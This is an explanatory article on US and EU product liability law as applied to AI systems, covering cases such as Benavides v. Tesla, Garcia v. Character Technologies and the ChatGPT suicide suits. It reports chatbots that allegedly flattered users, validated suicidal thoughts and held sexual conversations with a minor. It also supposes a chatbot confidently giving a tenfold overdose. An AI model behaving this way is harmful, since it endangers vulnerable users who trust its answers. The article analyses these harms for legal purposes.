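# Product liability law and harms from AI systems

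## What makes a product legally defective, and do the tests work for a system that learns?

Product liability law decides when the makers and sellers of a product must pay for injuries it causes. Courts developed it in cases about bottles, machine tools, cars and drugs. In recent years, injured people have brought similar claims over driver-assistance systems and AI chatbots, whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from instructions engineers wrote line by line. In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, developed by judges case by case. The European Union has a directive that its member states must put into their own law.

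The claims belong to tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a court can order compensation. Most accident claims in tort rest on negligence, which requires the injured person to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. A manufacturer that took every precaution can still owe damages if its product was defective, so the definition of "defective" matters a great deal.

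### How strict liability began

The American rule goes back to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was loading a restaurant refrigerator when a bottle of Coca-Cola exploded in her hand and left a deep five-inch cut. She could not identify any careless act by the bottling company, but the Supreme Court of California upheld her award. The majority inferred negligence from the accident itself because sound, properly filled bottles do not ordinarily explode. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that if a jury could find negligence whatever evidence of care the bottler produced, courts were already imposing liability without negligence and should do so openly.

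Traynor's reasons are still central to the subject. A manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against others, and the public cannot, so responsibility should fall where it will most reduce the danger. An injury may overwhelm the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. And an injured person can hardly identify the cause of a defect in a manufacturing process she has never seen. This last reason applies at least as strongly to a neural network, because even its developers often cannot explain why it produced a particular output.

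Nineteen years later, Traynor wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court of California in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963). William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combination power tool, to turn a piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer objected that he had waited more than ten months to give notice of his claim, which was too long under the law of sales. The court held that the law of sales did not govern, and that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when it markets a product knowing that buyers will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. Greenman's experts had also testified that the screws were inadequate and that there were better ways to fasten the parts. Such evidence later became central to most design cases.

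In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the rule as section 402A of its second Restatement of Torts. (A Restatement summarises American common law; courts give it weight, but it is not itself law.) Under section 402A, a commercial seller is liable for an unreasonably dangerous defect even if it took all possible care, provided the product reaches the user without substantial change. According to an official comment, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For example, butter is not unreasonably dangerous merely because it clogs arteries, but it is if it has been contaminated with poisonous fish oil.

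### Three kinds of defect

An exploding bottle differs visibly from its neighbours on the production line. A badly designed lathe looks like every other lathe of its model, and section 402A gave courts little help in judging it. The third Restatement, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (1998), replaced section 402A with separate standards for three kinds of defect. An NYU Law (2014) course outline reproduces the wording of its section 2:

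- A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however much care the maker took.
- It has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving that design out makes the product "not reasonably safe".
- It is defective for failure to warn when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced the foreseeable risks, again with the result that the product is not reasonably safe without them.

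Only liability for manufacturing defects is strict in Traynor's sense. The tests for design and warning defects use the negligence terms "foreseeable" and "reasonable", and the evidence is much the same as in a negligence case: what the maker could have known, what it could have done, and at what cost. A review in the legal journal Jotwell describes the third Restatement as setting a lower, "reasonably safe" standard for designs and warnings. The strict label still gives plaintiffs some advantages. They don't have to identify the person or decision at fault, and they can sue a retailer that had no part in the design.

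Lawyers call the comparison of designs the risk-utility test. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed a parallel idea in negligence law as an inequality. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the harm, L. The risk-utility test applies roughly the same reasoning to a design. A design is defective if it lacks a feasible change for which B < P × L, where B includes any usefulness lost and any new dangers created by the change.

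Some states do not require the plaintiff to prove an alternative design. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2015), the Supreme Court of Florida ruled for a construction supervisor who had breathed asbestos dust in the 1970s and developed a fatal cancer. The court kept the consumer-expectations test, under which a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers expect when used as intended or in another way the maker could reasonably foresee. Pennsylvania courts have also declined to adopt the third Restatement, though they have borrowed some of its principles. Even in Florida, the consumer test has limits. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) reported on a case about a complex medical device in which the appeal court allowed the trial judge to give the jury only the risk-utility test, because ordinary consumers form few expectations about equipment they receive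 only through a medical procedure.

### A chatbot that gives the wrong dose

Suppose a parent asks a general-purpose chatbot how much of a liquid painkiller to give a small child. The chatbot gives ten times the correct dose, in the same confident tone as its correct answers. The parent gives the child that amount, and the child suffers liver damage. Suppose also that a court treats the chatbot as a product, although American law is still unsettled on this point.

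When a model gives a parent an incorrect dose, the answer is hard to call a manufacturing defect, because every copy of the model contains the same weights and this copy matched its specification. The parent's lawyer would still prefer that category, since it requires no proof of a safer design, and could argue that the developer intended correct doses and the answer departed from that intention. But no maker intends injuries, so if a bad result were enough, every design defect would also be a manufacturing defect.

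A cleverer version of the argument treats each answer as a separate unit. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce the right dose once and the wrong dose the next time, much as a bottling line can produce thousands of sound bottles and then one that explodes. The comparison probably fails, because the developer chose the randomness as part of the design. The manufacturing category fits better when something went wrong in production or delivery, such as a corrupted file of weights or a server on which engineers forgot to switch on the safety filter. The case is harder when the training data included documents that the developer's own specification excluded, because the flaw would affect every copy, but every copy would also depart from the intended design.

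So the parent needs a design claim, and in most courts a reasonable alternative design. The parent could propose a filter that compares any stated dose with a published reference table, a rule that the model refuse all dosing questions and refer them to a pharmacist, or a different way of training the model. The parent must show more than that the alternative would have prevented this injury, because a change that prevents one injury may cause others. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one answer in 20,000 is dangerous, that 30% of people who get no answer guess or search elsewhere, and that one in 4,000 of those people ends up with a dangerous dose. Suppose also that the filter catches 80% of the dangerous answers and wrongly blocks 2% of the good ones.

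| Design | Dangerous doses from the chatbot, per million questions | Dangerous doses from elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Refusal rule | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Dose filter | 10 | 1.5 | 11.5 |

On these figures, the refusal rule would have saved this child but harmed more people overall than the unchanged design, while the filter would cut the total by more than three quarters. But if only a tenth of the people it refused went elsewhere, the refusal rule would lead to 25 dangerous doses, fewer than the unchanged design.

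To prove such figures, the plaintiff needs an expert who can put the same questions to the chatbot many times, with and without the filter, and count the errors. The plaintiff also needs access to the version the parent used, which the developer may have withdrawn, and evidence of what people do after a refusal, which may exist only in the developer's logs. It is much harder to prove that different training would have made the chatbot safer. Nobody knows what a retrained model would have answered until someone trains it, few claimants could pay for that, and the new training may worsen answers on other subjects. A rival's chatbot that gets the dose right is useful evidence. The developer's own later improvements are less useful because Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the use of improvements made after an injury to prove a defect, though a court may admit them if the developer disputes that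 a safer design was feasible.

AI systems also raise a timing problem that bottles did not. Section 2 judges a product at the time of sale or distribution. In Florida, a plaintiff must show that the defect existed both at the time of the accident and while the manufacturer possessed the product. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida restated this rule in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a ruling on Tesla's driving software. But a developer may change a hosted chatbot every week. One plausible reading is that a hosted model never leaves the developer's possession, so each conversation counts as a new distribution. That reading doesn't help with a model that a customer downloads and trains further, because the defect may have arisen after the model left the developer's possession.

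Under the consumer-expectations test, the parent could argue more simply that nobody expects a tenfold overdose from a product that answers medical questions fluently. The test's weakness is that public expectations of chatbots are still forming, partly through developers' advertising, and a public that grows used to errors will expect less safety.

### Is "AI can make mistakes" an adequate warning?

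Many chatbots display a general notice that AI can make mistakes. Under Florida law, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described it, a warning must make the potential harmful consequences apparent, with enough intensity that a reasonable person would take care in proportion to the danger. The general notice names no consequence and applies equally to a wrong date for a battle and a dangerous dose for a child. By contrast, the label that federal regulators required on asbestos from 1972 named both the activity and the result: breathing the dust "May Cause Serious Bodily Harm". A chatbot notice would be much more likely to meet Florida's standard if it appeared beside every dose the chatbot gave, told the user to check the figure against the medicine's packet, and mentioned overdose.

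The developer has two good replies. The first is that a maker has no duty to warn of a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows, and most people have heard that chatbots make things up. But a jury could reasonably find that they do not know a specific, confidently stated dose may be wrong by a factor of ten. The second reply, causation, is stronger. In Florida, a person who never read a warning generally cannot blame its wording, unless the fault in the warning stopped her from reading it. A parent who ignored the small grey line under the text box would have to argue that its size and placement were the fault.

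Even a good warning may not be enough. An official comment to section 402A let sellers assume that users would read and heed a warning, which in effect let a warning cure a dangerous design. The third Restatement reversed this. Under its comment l, quoted in *Remove Child Before Washing*, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so, and warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability* describes a Texas case in which a man saw a prominent warning against mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim, mounted it anyway, and suffered permanent brain damage when the tyre exploded. Other manufacturers used a safer design, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the judgment in his favour. If the dose filter was cheap and effective, a developer that relied on a notice instead would be in much the same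 position as the tyre maker.

### Medical AI, doctors and federal approval

When the user is a doctor, the learned-intermediary rule lets a manufacturer satisfy its duty to warn the patient by warning the doctor. In *Aubin*, the Supreme Court of Florida treated the rule as a question of reasonable reliance, asking whether warning the intermediary would give reasonable assurance that the information would reach the people whose safety depended on it. A firm that sells a dosing program to hospitals can therefore direct its warnings to physicians, but the parent using a chatbot at home has no such intermediary. The rule assumes that the doctor can use the warning to make a judgement about a particular patient. A doctor who learns only that the program errs in 2% of cases cannot tell which cases those are, so a useful warning would have to identify the patients or drugs for which the program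 performs badly. The rule covers only warnings and does not settle whether the maker should have built the program differently.

Federal law can bar a state claim altogether, which lawyers call preemption. The federal statute on medical devices forbids states to impose safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the US Supreme Court has held that the duties enforced in a tort suit can count as state requirements. The result depends on how the device reached the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had put a pacemaker through a shorter review, which checks whether a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Court let the patient's claims proceed because that review had imposed no specific safety requirements on the pacemaker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's artery.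 The FDA had reviewed the catheter's safety and effectiveness and granted it full premarket approval, and the Court held that the approval barred the patient's claims of negligence and strict liability. A claim survives full approval only if the state duty matches a federal requirement that the maker violated.

The FDA has let most AI-enabled devices onto the market through the shorter route, so *Lohr* is usually the closer precedent and their makers can still be sued. The maker of a general chatbot that has never gone through FDA review has no device approval to rely on.

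### Driving software before a jury: Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home to Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot combines cruise control with automatic steering, and the driver must supervise it at all times. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding the system's 45 mph limit, and was travelling at 62 mph when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and did not brake.

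The plaintiffs alleged all three kinds of defect and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the manufacturing and misrepresentation claims before trial (Stempel, 2025). The defence law firm WSHB, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, attributes the manufacturing ruling to Florida's settled distinction between manufacturing and design. The same distinction would probably defeat the parent's manufacturing claim against the chatbot.

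The design claim had two main parts. The first was that Tesla's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet the car let drivers engage it on a two-lane county road. As an alternative design, the plaintiffs pointed to Cadillac's Super Cruise, which was already on sale and did not work outside the roads it was designed for. In 2017, federal safety investigators had urged Tesla and others to adopt such limits. The second part concerned how the car monitored its driver. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months of ownership, and each time he could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed disabling automatic steering for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla answered that industry guidance in 2019 let the driver decide when to use the features, and that McGee might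 have reached for his phone in any car. Judge Bloom left both points to the jury.

These alternatives were ordinary rules placed around the learned part of the system. The plaintiffs did not have to explain the neural networks that recognise objects. This helped them, because their expert Mary Cummings could not determine whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed independently. The closest equivalent in the chatbot case is the dose filter. A plaintiff who argues only that the network should have produced a better output has a much harder case to prove.

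On warnings, Tesla argued that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking, but Judge Bloom thought the relevant question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. The product's name, Elon Musk's public statements and Tesla's own customer surveys all suggested that it might not be. McGee testified that he thought of the system as a "copilot". The manual contained repeated warnings of serious injury or death, in far more specific terms than any general AI notice. The claim still survived, in part because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on a touchscreen, according to Stempel.

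In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable and assigned it 33% of the fault, leaving 67% with McGee, who had already settled. *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* puts the total verdict at $329 million, including McGee's share. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's part as $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate for a loss. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement. The Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, in *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), reads the verdict as accepting both design theories. It also cautions that the verdict's reach may be limited, because most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, and in most states a driver who was 67% at fault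 would have collected nothing.

Judge Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (Electrek, 2026) reports Tesla's claim that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap applies to Tesla's own $42.6 million share, the amount it owes would fall to about $170 million. The case then went to a federal appeals court, where the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on July 9, 2026 (凤凰网科技 [ifeng Tech], 2026). They want the court to overturn the judgment or at least cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages, and they argue that excessive awards deter useful innovation.

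## Do American courts treat AI chatbots as products?

Nobody in the Tesla trial disputed that a car is a product, but chatbot developers do dispute that their chatbots are products, because strict liability applies to products and not to services or ideas. A shop that sells contaminated cough syrup is strictly liable, a doctor who recommends the wrong dose is liable only for negligence, and the publisher of a medical handbook is even harder to sue. If courts treat chatbots like doctors or handbooks, injured users will have to prove negligence. This may make little difference to claims about design, where the tests for negligence and strict liability are so similar. But negligence also requires a duty of care, which defendants often contest when someone has harmed himself, and users can more easily sue the companies that supplied parts under a product claim.

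### A mushroom guide, a flight chart and Instagram

The leading case on whether ideas count as products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, fell critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. The federal appeals court for California and other western states, the Ninth Circuit, ruled against them. The judges reasoned that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas, and that authors might keep useful ideas to themselves if they had to pay for every error regardless of fault. They also found that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents.

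In the same opinion, the Ninth Circuit judges accepted other courts' treatment of aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They added, without deciding, that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product. A court could decide the case of the wrong painkiller dose either way. The dose is given in a sentence of advice, like the description of a mushroom, but the parent relies on the number as a pilot relies on a chart.

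Lawsuits over social media gave courts a way to decide product status one alleged defect at a time. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases alleging that social media addicts children, declined to rule on whether a whole platform is a product. She instead asked whether each alleged defect resembled a defect in a physical object or was closer to ideas and expression, and she put weak parental controls and age checks in the first group. A month earlier, in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product claims in the parallel state litigation but let a negligence claim continue.

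In March 2026, the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, one of the California cases, found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which favours extending product liability to platforms. The jury therefore did not decide that Instagram or YouTube is a product, but the verdict shows that a plaintiff can win a case over software design without that label. Meta has asked the judge to throw the verdict out, arguing that the plaintiff was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

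### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The company's app, Character.AI, lets people chat with characters that imitate celebrities, fictional figures and therapists. Sewell began using it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, he became addicted within a couple of months, grew withdrawn, and did not understand that the character he loved was not real.

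In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let almost all of the claims go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and decide only whether they could support a valid claim.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Judge Conway found that courts were split on whether virtual platforms are products, and drew on a Florida case in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The trial court in that case treated the app as a product because the complaint concerned its design rather than ideas it conveyed. Garcia objected to both content and design in Character.AI. Her complaint cited sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, as well as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, characters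 programmed with human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Judge Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output as speech. Judge Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She thought the defendants had compared the characters to video-game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court wondered whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform hands its moderation decisions to an AI. The free-speech group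 FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force, because if the right belongs to the listener, it isn't obvious why the speaker's intentions should decide whether the output is protected, and readers plainly do get ideas from chatbots. Even if the output is speech, that would not end the case, because the First Amendment doesn't bar every claim for harm done with words.

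Judge Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require offensive physical contact for such a claim, and the alleged conduct was in any case directed at Sewell, not his mother. She allowed the negligence claim to proceed, reasoning that releasing the app had created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control.

No appeals court reviewed the order. Judge Conway refused permission for an early appeal in July 2025, and in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, after which the court dismissed the case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The agreement was one of several with families who had brought similar suits, according to Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The order does not bind other judges,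 though they may find it persuasive.

### Can a court separate the design from the words?

Judge Conway's distinction is easy to apply to features that work the same way whatever the chatbot writes, such as an age check that keeps out a 14-year-old. It is harder to apply to the mannerisms, because a character's "Uhm" is itself part of the text. It is harder still to apply to sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, because the only way to stop a chatbot from endorsing a user's delusions is to change what it writes.

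She linked the harmful conversations to the alleged design defects by saying that the conversations were possible only because of the defects. That reasoning could eliminate the rule in *Winter* that ideas are not products. The false description of a mushroom in that case also reached readers only because the publisher had designed a production process without a fact-checker. If every harmful sentence counts as the result of a design choice, the rule no longer exempts any of them from product liability.

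A better reason to treat some of these tendencies as design is that they result from the developer's choice of training method. Training a model to please its users makes agreement more likely across millions of conversations, and engineers can measure that tendency and compare it with the tendency of a differently trained model, as with the error rates in the dosing example. The developer usually hasn't chosen the individual sentences and may never see them, whereas a publisher prints a particular statement that somebody wanted to make. On this view, a claim that the model validates suicidal thoughts in some measurable share of conversations is about design, while a claim that one answer about mushrooms was false looks much more like *Winter*, unless the developer sold the chatbot as a tool for identifying mushrooms. Judges would still have to decide the cases in between, and the free-speech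 objection would remain, since an order to make a model less agreeable is an order about what it writes.

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. Seven other plaintiffs, some of them bereaved families, sued in November and asked the state courts to handle their cases and *Raine* together. Their petition lists the alleged design defects: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like displays of empathy, heightened sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and constant availability that could displace human relationships. It also alleges inadequate safety testing and a failure to warn.

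In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had broken the terms of use, which barred minors from using the product without a parent's consent and barred anyone from bypassing its safeguards. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury could take that figure as evidence that the safeguards worked, but also as evidence that the system repeatedly detected a crisis and the conversations continued.

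No judge in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product, and the proceeding's title is only an administrative label. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition to bring together the first twelve cases (JCCP 5431) on February 3, 2026. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. Murphy paused the cases until a judge was assigned to run them, and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. By December 1 the proceeding had reportedly grown to 33 cases. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) describes a suit by a Lebanese family whose son, Mathias Habib, died at 15.

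Other courts will face the same question. In a suit over another man's suicide, Google argued in May 2026 that product liability is not suited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI failed to get a federal case over a murder-suicide dismissed or paused. However, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, it had relied on the existence of a related state case, which has nothing to do with whether ChatGPT is a product.

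Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, following Florida's suit in June. The primary charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). A state can prove deception without proving that ChatGPT is a product, so these suits may succeed even if the families' product claims fail.

### Does Section 230 cover text that a model generates?

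Section 230 is a 1996 federal statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. It has defeated many suits against social media companies over their users' posts. A service loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. For chatbots, the dispute is therefore over who created the answer.

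Developers can argue that a model recombines other people's text in response to a user's request. The user's contribution can be large, as when someone asks for an insulting story about a named neighbour. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators, though Reason notes that this status has no clear legal precedent. *Defamation by chatbot*, in the Daily Journal, counters that some false statements existed nowhere until a chatbot produced them. It also cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people too speak by rearranging words they have met before, and nobody concludes that they create nothing. The statute's wording strengthens this reply, because a developer can lose protection by being only partly responsible for the content. A developer would have a better case if its chatbot had copied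 the wrong dose word for word from a website.

Judge Conway's order in *Garcia* does not mention Section 230, although some press accounts say that courts have already rejected that defence for chatbots. OpenAI invoked the statute in its answer to the Raines' complaint, but the court does not appear to have ruled on it.

The closest decision, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns advertising. Investors said they had lost money to fraudulent share promotions on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text after scammers entered what they wanted to promote. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 in March 2026. He wrote that the scammers supplied the inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". On the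 same day he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' ads. In June, he dismissed *Bouck* as well, because a federal securities statute bars such state-law claims when they rest on the defendant's false statements, and the investors had avoided Section 230 by attributing the statements to Meta.

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots run a similar risk. They want to show that the developer created the harmful words, to get past Section 230, but they also want the case to be about something other than words, to get past *Winter* and the First Amendment. The two positions are compatible if the claim concerns how the developer trained the model, but quoting pages of disturbing conversation in the complaint makes it easier for the defendant to argue that the plaintiff's real grievance is the content.

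Appeals courts may not settle the matter soon. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a Ninth Circuit panel dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal immediately against rulings denying it Section 230 protection. Under that decision, a developer that is denied this protection at the start of a federal case in the western states will generally have to wait until the case ends to appeal, and many cases settle first.

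### When the model is only a component

The company that trained a model often has no dealings with the person who is hurt, because another firm has built the model into its own app. Under the third Restatement, a component maker is liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

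Garcia used this doctrine against Google. She alleged that engineers had first built the model underlying Character.AI at Google, that Google had contributed technology to the app's development, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. Google denied making any part of the app. Judge Conway said that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used similar technology that Google had made public, but she found that the allegations went further and described substantial participation. Her reasoning is generous to Garcia in one respect, because renting out computers, even indispensable ones, is not obviously participation in an app's design. *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* concludes that existing law is flexible enough to handle AI harms without new doctrines, but the ruling is weak support for that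 conclusion because Garcia did not have to prove her allegations.

Suppose the parent's dosing question goes to a childcare app, which passes it through an interface to a general model on the developer's servers. The simpler claim is that the model itself was defective. The developer would answer that it sells an all-purpose part and that the app maker should have added a dose filter. Courts generally do not hold makers of all-purpose parts liable when a buyer puts a sound part to an unsuitable use, but a model that confidently gives ten times the right dose may not be a sound part. The other claim, that the developer substantially participated in the app's design, is harder to prove if the developer offers every customer the same interface on the same terms. In a case Judge Conway cited, a seat maker designed car seats jointly with the manufacturer Saturn, and even that did not count as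 substantial participation. A developer whose engineers trained a special version of the model for the childcare app, or wrote its instructions, would be much more exposed to liability.

Downloadable weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, raise a further difficulty because anyone can alter them. The weights are the working part of the model, so publishing them is more than publishing an idea. But the developer takes no part in what strangers build with them, so a plaintiff would have to argue that the weights were defective on release. Section 402A's "substantial change" condition is another obstacle when someone has retrained the model to remove its safeguards. Judges might draw on two machinery cases from New York's highest court. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and the court held that the manufacturer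 was not liable for the resulting injury. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder whose guard had been removed, the court held that a manufacturer may still have to warn against a modification it can foresee. Developers of open models can foresee that people will remove safeguards, but a warning would do little good when the person removing them intends harm and the victim never sees the warning. No American court appears to have applied the component doctrine to a model supplied through a standard interface or to downloadable weights.

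### Bills that would settle the question

Judges are deciding feature by feature whether AI chatbots are products. Legislators could decide the question by statute, as the European Union has done for software. California has taken a smaller step by barring anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, since January 2026, from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

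In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let injured people sue developers in federal court on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. A firm that deploys someone else's system would also be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system, which would shift some responsibility for altered open models to those who alter them. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee but has not become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

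The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes it as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. One clause would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would suit a case where an AI agent damages a stranger's computer system, which doesn't raise the question of whether words are a product. It is less clear that the clause would help a family like the Raines, because Adam was a ChatGPT user, not a third party.

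## When must an AI maker pay under European product liability law?

The European Union has largely settled by legislation whether software counts as a product, a question American judges are still deciding. Under a directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026, software, including AI systems, is a product, and its developer must pay for injuries caused by a defect even if the developer took every care. The directive replaces one from 1985 and keeps much of its structure.

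### The 1985 directive and the horseradish case

Under the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), a producer is strictly liable for damage caused by a defect in its product. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are "entitled to expect", given its presentation, its expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. This is closer to the American consumer-expectations test than to the comparison of designs. Because the standard is what people are entitled to expect, the public may be entitled to better chatbots even if it has grown used to their errors.

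Software fitted these rules badly. The directive defined products as movable things, plus electricity, and *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the status of software as controversial. A producer could also escape liability by showing that the defect had probably arisen after it put the product into circulation. That defence suits goods that stay the same after sale better than software that its maker updates every month. The directive covered death, injury and damage to private property, but not loss of data.

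The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on harmful advice in its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a herbal expert's tip to treat rheumatic pain by applying grated horseradish for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service that the paper merely carried. The advice had nothing to do with how the newspaper was presented or used, so it was not one of the newspaper's inherent characteristics. This matches the American ruling on the mushroom encyclopedia, and here too the reader could still bring a claim based on fault.

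### What the 2024 directive changes

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) adds software to the definition of a product in Article 4. Its recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles and guide their interpretation, clarify that software counts however it is supplied, whether as a program on a phone or a model on a distant server. They also treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer.

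Article 2 excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A developer that publishes model weights at no charge may qualify, but only if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Supplying software in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers to its paid cloud service. A firm that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, whether or not the exclusion covers the software's developer.

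Article 8 makes component makers liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product. In the earlier example of a childcare app that passes a dosing question to a general model, the parent could sue both companies for the full amount if a defect in the model made the app defective. The model's developer would not be liable if it proved that the defect came from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions. Anyone who substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer.

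Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce what a manufacturer owes. In the Florida Autopilot case, Tesla had to pay only its 33% share of the compensatory damages. Under the European rule, the couple beside the road could have recovered all their compensation from Tesla.

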